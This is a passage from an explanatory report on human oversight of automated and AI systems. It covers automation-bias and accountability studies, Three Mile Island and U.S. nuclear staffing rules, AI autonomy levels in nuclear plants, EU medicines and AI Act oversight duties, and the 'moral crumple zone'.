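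Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not have this effect. This matters for how regulators write their rules, because an examiner who answers only for completing a form by the start of the shift has a reason to finish on time but no new reason to question the sensor.

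Evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights that included automation failures. Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their flying. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

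Few others have tried to repeat the result. In a review of the field, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's and Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In the 2017 study, 52 students picked out enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability eliminated the difference. This supports Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 result, though it also comes from students doing a short task.

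Wilkins then ran his own 40-person experiment, using a computer game with no experimenter acting as an authority figure. People who expected an interview played differently from the rest, but he had told the rest that he was not collecting data, so they may have stopped trying. The game also did not measure whether people caught a machine's errors.

The hiring experiment in *Check the box!* (2023) suggests that the wording of the message matters. Participants checked an AI system's recommendations more thoroughly when told that the system could make mistakes, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Telling people they are responsible is a weaker measure than making them expect to defend a decision in an interview, but it is closer to a clause in a job description.

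*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment due to run until December 2027, is testing how accountability for an AI's errors affects people's use of its forecasts. None of the completed studies followed people for months. An interview an hour later is also more immediate than a court case like the one that followed Brumadinho, which may come years later or never. The regulators' premise therefore has some support, but only for accountability that covers accuracy and that people expect to face soon.

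### Losing the skill to check

To catch a machine's errors, even a motivated reader has to know how to do the job without it. The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, counting only procedures done without it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

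All 19 doctors were experienced, so a loss that large would be alarming. Margondai and colleagues summarise the objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń's team did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial found that the same type of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less likely that doctors came to depend on it.

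Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have kept the skill but paid less attention on days without the AI's prompts. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided.

Aviation has better evidence. Stephen Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that airline pilots who relied on automation could still fly by hand quite well, but had lost some of their ability to keep track of the aircraft's situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. In a gas alarm, similar losses would affect how people interpret the alarm and decide what to do, the steps that automation has mostly left to them.

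Some tools have had the opposite effect. Two meta-analyses of classroom studies, also cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem-solving. But a pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, whereas AI that interprets a scan takes over that part as well.

### Remedies

Explaining the machine's reasoning to people is a popular remedy, but it has a poor record. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from explanations or from displaying the AI's confidence.

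A lack of feedback may explain the results of that meta-analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed its experiments and found that few had told participants whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with better combined results when participants also received this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. This compares different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. Feedback is also hard to give on judgments such as a dam's stability, because the right answer takes a long time to become clear.

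Studies conflict on whether judging a case before seeing an AI's advice protects people from its errors. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), members of the public in Spain judged the guilt of imaginary defendants with wrong advice from an AI. They were more accurate if they gave their own judgment before seeing the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, found that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its recommendation first. The heart-sound study found no such protection, because participants later abandoned their own correct answers.

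An organisation can still use people's first answers to detect a malfunctioning AI, even if those people later change their minds. Suppose that doctors working alone classify 75% of heart sounds correctly and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree on 30% of the sounds with an AI that is 90% accurate, and on 75% with one that is always wrong. Across 240 readings, a hospital would almost certainly notice a rise from 30% to 75%, even if no single doctor did. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction. However, somebody has to do every first reading properly, which takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

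Planting errors in a machine's output is one way to measure how often people catch its mistakes at work. Margondai and colleagues recommend this, as does the governance adviser Mark Neely (2026) in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Neely would also set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Neither source cites a trial of the method with people who review AI output. Airport security has long done something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into baggage X-rays.

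The main practical difficulty is planting enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. But at a site with ten real machine misses a year, adding 100 planted ones would make errors 11 times as common. That might keep reviewers alert, which would be a benefit in itself, but the measured rate would then apply only while the planting continued. The site would also have to make sure that nobody dismissed a real alarm as another test.

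Selective referral avoids some of these problems by giving people only the cases where they are likely to help. *From model failure to system harm* cites a method that reduced automation bias by withholding some of the AI's recommendations. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so a loss is also plausible. The Swedish screening trial, in which software chose the images that needed a second radiologist, is much stronger evidence that referral can work.

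But an AI that had broken down as badly as the one in the heart-sound study might refer no cases. Random checks of the cases it keeps would provide some protection. If it began to get one case in 20 wrong and the checker caught half of the errors, about 120 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it got only one in 1,000 wrong, the same chance would require about 6,000 checks.

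## Nuclear control rooms: when a reactor needs a licensed operator

The crew of a nuclear control room may face a hundred abnormal readings within minutes and have to decide whether to leave the plant's automatic safety systems alone, whereas participants in most of these experiments judged one case at a time. American law has long required licensed operators in the room for such moments. Newer rules relax that requirement for reactors that stay safe whatever the operators do.

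### A licence to read the instruments

A reactor operator starts the reactor, adjusts its power, watches its temperatures, pressures and water levels, and follows written procedures when something goes wrong. In an emergency, a protection system usually acts first, shutting the reactor down automatically when a reading passes a preset limit. The operator is therefore in the loop for a start-up, which needs human action, and on the loop for an emergency shutdown, which the operator supervises.

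The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the staffing rules for reactors in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Section 50.54(k) requires a licensed operator or senior operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Section 50.54(m) sets a minimum crew for each shift. A site with one running reactor needs two operators and two senior operators, who may direct the operators' work. Two reactors that share a control room need three operators and two senior operators.

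Under US federal regulations (eCFR), nobody may act as an operator or senior operator without a personal licence, however well they understand the reactor. The licence covers a particular plant, the holder cannot transfer it, and it expires after six years. To keep it active, the holder must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months.

Much of the licensing test concerns reading instruments. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, the practical part samples from 13 tasks, including identifying alarms and explaining what instrument readings mean. Operators must then keep requalifying, which, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, requires practice on the plant's own controls as well as study.

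### Three Mile Island

The minimum crew sizes date from the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Before then, according to the NRC, a plant needed only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. But understaffing was not the main problem that night, because four licensed men were on duty, the number the NRC later made the minimum for a single reactor.

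The reactor heated water to about 300°C under roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which kept the water from boiling. A tank partly full of steam, called the pressuriser, controlled the pressure. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours.

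When the control system cut power to the valve's actuator, a light on the control panel went out and the valve normally closed. No instrument measured whether the valve had moved. The crew took the dark light to mean the valve was closed.

The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. The pipe beyond it was at about 285°F (140°C), and the plant's procedure treated anything above 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly into that pipe for some time, so the crew was used to high temperatures there. As at Pike River, people had a reason to dismiss a true reading because they knew of an existing fault. A gauge that showed the escaped water collecting in a tank was behind the main panels, where the operators couldn't see it.

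More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Even at ten seconds each, reading and assessing a hundred alarms would have taken 17 minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the presidential commission that investigated it, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

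The crew made its worst decision less than five minutes into the accident. Emergency pumps had automatically started forcing water into the reactor, but the operators shut one down and cut the flow from the other because the pressuriser was filling up. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, and because no gauge measured the water above the core, they judged it from the pressuriser level. The level reading was correct, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the pressuriser while the total amount of water fell, and about half of the core melted.

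The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the pumps running. Their intervention counts as a false override in the net-value formula. It led to the loss of the reactor and a cleanup that cost about $1bn, although people nearby received very little radiation. The crew also ended the leak, about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began, by closing a backup valve at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift.

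The crew could have known about this problem. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its crew found the open valve in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

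### Better meters, procedures and practice

One of the most useful changes after the accident was a simple piece of automated analysis:

**margin to boiling = boiling point at the current pressure − current water temperature**

At 149 bar, near the plant's normal pressure, water boils at about 342°C, so water at 300°C is 42°C below boiling. If the pressure falls to 90 bar, the boiling point drops to about 303°C and the margin shrinks to 3°C. At 70 bar, the boiling point is about 286°C, so the water turns to steam. The crew had the temperature and pressure readings and could have looked up the boiling point in a table, but nobody combined them in time. A meter can now calculate the margin continuously at almost no cost.

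The NRC also required changes to control room displays and to the staff who support the crew. Its rules for new designs, in the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, still address many of the same problems.

| Problem at Three Mile Island | Requirement for new designs |
|---|---|
| The light showed the command sent to the relief valve | Direct indication of whether a relief valve is open or closed |
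| The crew had to assemble the plant's condition from scattered gauges | A display of the main safety measurements, with trends on demand |
| Closed valves blocked the backup supply to the steam generators for eight minutes before anyone noticed | Automatic indication when somebody has bypassed a safety system |
| The crew met a situation outside its training | Engineering expertise available to every shift |

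Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures, which had required the crew to identify what had broken before choosing a response. The new procedures start from symptoms, such as a shrinking margin to boiling, and direct the crew to restore cooling even if nobody knows the cause. This moves some of the judgment from operators, who have minutes to decide, to the engineers who write the procedures over months. Operators train on the procedures in full-scale simulators, where they can repeatedly practise responding to failures such as a stuck valve.

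To manage alarm floods, software in newer control rooms ranks the alarms and hides those that follow from a fault the crew already knows about. This helps, but it can conceal a second fault. If a stopped pump normally causes 30 further alarms and the software hides all 30, the crew may miss a leak that triggers one of them.

American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. This record is encouraging, but it cannot show how much the larger crews, better instruments and better training each contributed, because they were introduced together.

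### Making the reader unnecessary

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Three Mile Island's reactor produced about 2,800 megawatts of heat at full power, and a reactor of that size still produces around 28 megawatts two hours after a shutdown. A microreactor that produces 10 megawatts at full power would produce only about 0.1 megawatts after the same time, and air flowing past the vessel might remove that heat without a pump or an operator.

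The NRC's new licensing rules, 10 CFR Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, and developers may choose them over the older rules (NRC, 2026). Under Part 53, each plant proposes a staffing plan for the NRC to approve instead of following fixed crew numbers. The requirements depend on whether safety relies on human action.

The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five tests a design must pass to qualify as a plant that does not rely on people. The plant must meet its safety limits without human action, and a risk analysis must show the same for the events it covers. The designer may not assign any function needed for safety to a person. The backup layers of protection may not depend on important human actions. Finally, the safety features must work without manual help when equipment fails, and credible human errors must not be able to disable them.

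Three Mile Island would have failed that last test because its crew could turn off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The NRC is therefore asking how people might harm safety as well as how they might help. Better analysis of instrument readings would not be enough for a plant to pass. If software correctly tells an operator to open a valve, but safety depends on the operator opening it, the plant still relies on human action.

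The two classes of plant have different staff under the eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* and *Facility licensee requirements*.

| | Safety relies on human action | Safety does not rely on human action |
|---|---|---|
| Who may work the controls | Operators and senior operators with individual licences | "Generally licensed" reactor operators |
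| Crew size | Enough to maintain the safety functions, supported by studies of human performance | Enough to monitor every fuelled reactor continually, with somebody responsible at all times |
| Supervision | Senior operators supervise the others | No separate senior licence |
| Who must approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence | A senior operator | A generally licensed operator |

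Under a general licence, the regulation itself licenses everyone who holds the post and meets the conditions. The plant trains and examines these operators under NRC-approved programmes. The licence stops applying when the person leaves a job that may involve the controls, according to CustomsMobile's *Cessation of individual applicability* (2026). A named person is still on duty, but the NRC no longer assesses that person individually.

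### Operators somewhere else

Part 53 could allow an operator to work away from the plant. In both classes, operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location", which need not be a control room beside the reactor. At a plant that does not rely on people, they must also be able to receive plant data, send out maintenance staff promptly and carry out the emergency plan.

A Part 53 plant may also change its output automatically to follow electricity demand, without a licensed person watching each change. An automatic system or an operator must be able to refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. Somebody must still monitor the reactor around the clock, so the plant has a person on the loop even when it runs automatically.

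The NRC has proposed going further for the smallest reactors. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May, would create a separate set of rules, Part 57. According to the summary in the NRC's *proposed part57*, applicants could include off-site or autonomous operation in their designs, and staffing requirements would reflect operators' smaller role. Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

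Those provisions are not settled. The NRC asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous operation, with answers due by 15 June (Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026)). Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October, since *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order to speed up licensing.

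Existing plants may also get more flexibility in licensing control-room staff under a broad revision of reactor rules that the NRC proposed in September (gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### AI that analyses plant data

A reactor that does not need a human reader for safety may still have one, and software can increasingly help that person or take over the reading. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned Adelard, a safety consultancy, to study how it could allow this safely. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is advice to the regulator, not a set of rules. It divides AI systems into four levels of autonomy, similar to those in the NRC's plan for regulating AI.

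| Level | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Retrieves or summarises plant data | Interprets the data and decides |
| Advice | Highlights anomalies or suggests actions | Reviews each suggestion and must accept it before it takes effect |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within fixed limits, such as adjusting the flow in a pipe | Watches and can veto |
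| Full autonomy | Plans complex actions across several systems | Provides limited oversight |

How much human oversight a system needs should depend mainly on how much harm would follow if the AI failed, how independently it acts, and how well its interface lets an operator question an output and find out what has gone wrong. Adelard counts logs and procedures as part of that interface, so a good screen with no record of past outputs would be a poor basis for oversight.

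Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses of AI. More critical uses might require AI that acts only on request, and some functions are probably too critical for AI altogether. Full autonomy would suit only systems that don't affect safety, or those with physical limits on what they can do, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

This caution arises because it is hard to predict how an AI system will fail. Engineers normally justify a safety system by listing its possible failures and showing that something else will catch each one. With a trained model, they have no detailed specification to check its behaviour against, and a small change in its input can produce a very different output. Retraining it to fix one error may introduce others elsewhere. Adelard also warns against treating a model's stated confidence as a probability, which weakens any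 plan to send only the low-confidence cases to people.

Automatic monitors can keep the AI's outputs within safe limits, but if they stop the AI, a person will probably have to take over, because conventional software is unlikely to be able to do the same job. If it could, the plant would have used it instead. Yet a plant may have bought the AI so that fewer or less skilled people could do more work. Adelard asks whether those people would have the time, experience and knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, particularly a plausible one that produces no other symptom.

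Adelard says operators should be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. By that standard, automated analysis would add to the training an operator needs, because the operator would also have to learn how the AI fails. Adelard does not say how operators would keep up a skill they seldom use.

The study is less clear about highly autonomous systems. It predicts that their overseers will only review logs and make periodic checks, but elsewhere it calls for a human in the loop who actively looks for signs of failure. If the software acts too fast for a person to approve each step, a plant cannot have both, and Adelard's suggestion to reduce the system's autonomy is the more convincing solution.

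Adelard suggests that AI could also check the operator by raising an alert when its conclusion differs from theirs, which might reduce mistakes in complex or monotonous work. Such a system could have raised an alert when the crew at Three Mile Island cut the emergency water, but the margin-to-boiling meter could have done the same with one subtraction. British law requires plant operators to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and Adelard expects AI to be hard to justify where conventional software can reliably do the job.

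### How small a crew can be

The financial case for smaller crews is strongest at small reactors. Suppose each post needs five people to cover every hour of the year, and each person costs $200,000 a year. A crew of four posts costs $4m a year. At a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90% of the time, this adds about $0.50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At a 5-megawatt microreactor that runs as often, it adds about $101, probably enough to make the project uneconomic. One post shared among ten such microreactors would add about $2.50 per megawatt-hour.

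The NRC expects Part 57 to save between $3.76bn and $11.84bn, mainly through fewer exemption requests and quicker reviews. Developers could get much of that benefit even if the NRC kept stricter staffing rules.

There is also a safety argument for relying less on operators. If a reactor really does cool itself, a person has few opportunities to prevent harm and could still cause some. Some evidence suggests that a small crew can manage many small reactors. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* covers exemptions from the fixed crew numbers for plants under the older rules. In 2021, after testing crews in a simulator, the NRC accepted that three licensed operators could run up to 12 reactors designed by the American company NuScale from one control room. But the test designers had to choose the emergencies, so the tests are better evidence of how crews handle foreseen problems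 than unexpected ones.

The main argument against very small crews is that a plant passes the Part 53 tests based on the events its designers analysed, and an accident may involve one they didn't. In 2011 a tsunami disabled most of the cooling at Fukushima Daini, a Japanese plant a few miles from the one that melted down. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restore power to the pumps, and all four reactors shut down safely. A remote operator could not have laid that cable. A reactor that needs no pumps might never require such work, but only if its designers are right about what can go wrong.

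Having one operator oversee a fleet of reactors adds another risk, that several may need help at the same time. Suppose each of ten reactors needs the operator's attention for one hour in every thousand. If their problems are unrelated, two or more will need attention at once for only about 24 minutes a year. But a storm, a regional power failure or a bad software update could affect all ten together. The operator would then face ten sets of alarms, with less practice on each plant than its own crew would have. Adelard makes a similar point about AI, that copies of the same model can all fail in the same way.

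One compromise is to let a remote operator watch the fleet in normal conditions and keep enough trained people within reach to send to several sites. Part 53 requires the ability to dispatch staff promptly, but how many people and how quickly would depend on the plant's approved plan. A regulator could test the arrangement by simulating a fault at every reactor at once.

The NRC has kept a role for human judgment even at plants that pass all five tests. If an emergency requires an action that the plant's licence forbids, a generally licensed operator, at a minimum, must approve it first. That operator may have spent years watching a reactor that never needed intervention, and people's attention tends to fade in such work.

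## European rules on what the human overseer must do

The new American nuclear rules keep a licensed person at every reactor but can reduce that person's duties. European Union laws differ in how specifically they define the human's job. Medicines law requires a named professional to certify each batch of a drug before the manufacturer may sell it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make human oversight possible and assign capable people to it, but mostly lets them decide who those people are and how much they check.

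### The person who certifies a medicine

Every company that makes medicines in the EU must have at least one Qualified Person, who has a relevant degree, such as pharmacy or chemistry, and practical experience in drug manufacture. This person certifies in a register that each batch meets manufacturing standards and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. The batch stays in the warehouse until it is certified, so the Qualified Person is in the loop. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties.

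The Qualified Person does little of the analysis. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) lists about twenty things this person must ensure, including that the company has audited its suppliers, validated its processes and investigated anything that went wrong. The Qualified Person may delegate these checks and rely on the company's quality system, but needs continuing assurance that the system is reliable.

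The Qualified Person has more discretion to refuse a batch than to certify one. Suppose a mixing tank unexpectedly runs two degrees too warm for ten minutes. The Qualified Person may certify the batch if the product still meets its registered specifications and an investigation finds that any effect on quality or safety is negligible. If the product fails a specification, they may not certify it, even if they believe the failure is harmless. They can still refuse a batch that passed every test. A mistaken refusal wastes a batch and sometimes causes a shortage, but the law prevents the more dangerous mistake of dismissing a failed test and certifying the batch.

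Annex 16 also divides responsibility between the Qualified Person, who answers for the batch, and the company that holds the marketing authorisation, which answers for the medicine's safety, quality and effectiveness over its lifetime.

### Releasing a batch on process data

With a regulator's approval, a manufacturer can replace some tests on the finished product with data that instruments collect during production. Annex 17 of the same guide calls this real-time release testing. For example, a near-infrared probe can estimate the drug content of thousands of tablets as they leave the press, whereas a laboratory might test a few dozen. Under parametric release, the manufacturer can rely on the steriliser's records instead of a sterility test for products sterilised in their final container.

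Parametric release sounds like a relaxation, but the test it replaces is weak. A typical sterility test uses 20 containers. If one container in 1,000 is contaminated, the chance that the sample includes a contaminated one is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The steriliser's records provide much stronger evidence, because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate:

**expected survivors per container = starting number × 10^(−minutes at temperature ÷ minutes needed to kill 90%)**

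If a container starts with 1,000 hardy spores and each minute at 121°C kills 90% of them, nine minutes leaves about one surviving spore per million containers. Showing this by testing would take about three million containers with no failures, and the tests would destroy them all.

The calculation holds only for containers that received the heat the thermometer recorded. If the thermometer hangs in a warm part of the steriliser, it may record nine minutes of effective heat while containers in a cold corner get five, which leaves a surviving spore in about one in 100 of those containers. Engineers therefore map the steriliser beforehand to find its coldest point. A Qualified Person who certifies a batch on process data relies on that map, so cheap measurement has moved the important judgment from reading a test result to deciding whether the measurements can be trusted.

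Annex 17 also bars manufacturers from using finished-product tests to release a batch whose real-time data fail. Otherwise a company could collect two kinds of evidence and use whichever passed.

### Annex 22 and the choice between testing and review

In July 2025, a working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) proposed a new annex on AI, *Annex 22*. PIC/S brings together medicines inspectorates from many countries. The draft covers machine learning in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials.

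For critical uses, the draft permits only static, deterministic models. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. This excludes generative AI, including large language models. A practical advantage of the restriction is that the model on the production line is the one the company tested. In non-critical work, a company could use generative AI if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the outputs were fit for purpose.

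A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company first has to measure how well its human inspectors perform. Suppose they catch 90% of cracked vials. To show with 95% confidence that a model does at least as well, the company could test it on 29 cracked vials, and the model would have to catch every one. If the inspectors catch 99%, the company would need 299 vials. Under the draft, companies should also have enough test data for each relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect, so ten types would take 290 or 2,990 defective vials. A good factory may take years to produce that many, and the draft discourages companies from generating artificial ones.

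A company may test a model less thoroughly if the model only informs an operator's decision. The company must then define the operator's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". If a critical process uses a lightly tested model, the operator may have to check every output.

Few rules on human oversight require a company to check the overseer's performance as part of the process. The draft sets no minimum catch rate and no method for measuring catch rates, though planting defects would be an obvious one. A company would have a weak case for testing its model less if its operators did no better than the readers in the experiments described earlier.

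The draft makes an expert in the manufacturing process responsible for describing what the model is for and setting the standard it must meet. It does not mention the Qualified Person, who would presumably rely on that expert's work just as they rely on the steriliser map.

The final version may not keep the restriction on generative AI. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and according to GMP Publishing, many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on named technologies. The EMA is reconsidering the point and scheduled a two-day workshop on it from 30 June 2026 (GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*). IntuitionLabs (2026), which sells AI services to drug makers, noted that no final version had replaced the draft by August, and its guide *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described a consultation draft in October.

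### Article 14 and Article 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties to the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and to the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply and AI in many medical devices, such as software that reads mammograms.

Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (INNOQ's *Article 14*). It also lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table apply the list to breast screening.

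| The overseer must be able to | Example in breast screening |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know which cancers the software tends to miss, and notice when its scores shift after an equipment change |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a "normal" tag may make a reader less careful |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a risk score of 10 means |
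| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Recall a woman whose images the software rated as normal |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Return the clinic to full human reading |

The last two powers, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in full, help only when the overseer correctly judges that the machine is wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island could override the emergency pumps, and destroyed the reactor by doing so. Article 14 requires providers to make overrides possible but sets no standard for how often they should be correct.

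Another weakness is that the clause on automation bias requires only that the overseer can stay aware of the bias, according to the text published by activeMind.legal. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act puts this duty on providers and so does not adequately address causes in the design and setting of the work. A hospital that gives a radiologist 20 seconds per image encourages automation bias, whatever warnings the software displays. Awareness may also be a poor defence, since even physicians trained in the use of AI followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output.

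Article 26 fills part of this gap by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Authority may be the most valuable of these. At Pike River, the controllers who saw the gas alarms had neither the training to interpret them nor clear instructions for responding. But the same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the company largely decides how much time and support is enough.

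Nobody yet knows how regulators will enforce these duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

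### Does the AI Act require a named individual?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 identifies a particular person as the overseer. Article 14 refers to "natural persons". Article 26 requires a deployer to choose actual people, but the deployer need not register them with a regulator or keep the same person in the role. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the person is, and suspects that many companies will use whoever is already there, including former senior staff who have returned as contractors.

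The Act comes closest to naming someone in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. The Act requires an identifiable human check for no other kind of system.

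| | Qualified Person | Overseer under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Set by law | Whatever competence the role needs |
| Known to the regulator by name | Yes | Not required |
| Must approve each case | Yes, each batch | Only for biometric matches |
| If the person does nothing | The batch stays in the warehouse | The system may keep running |
| Who faces penalties | The person and the company | The company, with fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover |

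Other laws can still make specific people responsible for a decision. German screening rules, for example, would continue to require two doctors for each mammogram, whatever the AI Act requires of the software. Where no such law exists, a company could comply with Article 26 by training a rotating team, yet never be able to say which member was answerable for a particular decision.

The AI Act is flexible for good reason, because the same two articles have to cover a chatbot that screens job applicants and software that balances an electricity grid, and no single profession could supply overseers for both. Medicines law covers one industry, which already had suitable professionals when legislators created the post.

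### Green's survey of 41 policies

The best-known case against relying on such overseers is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a 2022 paper by the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green. Green surveyed 41 policies, from several countries, that called for some form of human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green found that the policies depend on abilities that people mostly lack. In experiments, people defer to wrong advice, overrule good advice and are poor at telling the two apart.

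Green's second objection is that oversight policies can make matters worse. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, describes this as the danger of false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. An agency that would never let an inaccurate algorithm decide alone may be willing to buy one if an official signs each result. If the official catches few errors, the policy has allowed harm that a ban would have prevented.

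Since February 2026, British data protection law has given people subject to a significant decision made solely by a machine the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. A public body can therefore avoid the safeguards by giving an official meaningful involvement in the decision.

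A demanding definition of "meaningful" would limit the problem. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that standard, a conscientious reviewer who overturns more good outputs than bad ones is not providing meaningful oversight. Few organisations could show that they met the standard without measuring how often their reviewers were right. Britain's courts apply a different test to public officials. Under the Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case, a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. This test is easier to apply because a court can examine what the official looked at, but an official can make every reasonable inquiry and still accept a wrong recommendation.

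Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Annex 22 would apply a similar idea on a smaller scale by requiring companies that want to rely on an operator to monitor the operator's performance.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which came up in the Brumadinho case, describes how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame after a failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after icing disrupted the airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to handle a confusing situation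 at short notice.

In a similar later case, a car that Uber was testing in computer-controlled mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's original emergency braking system to turn off when the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

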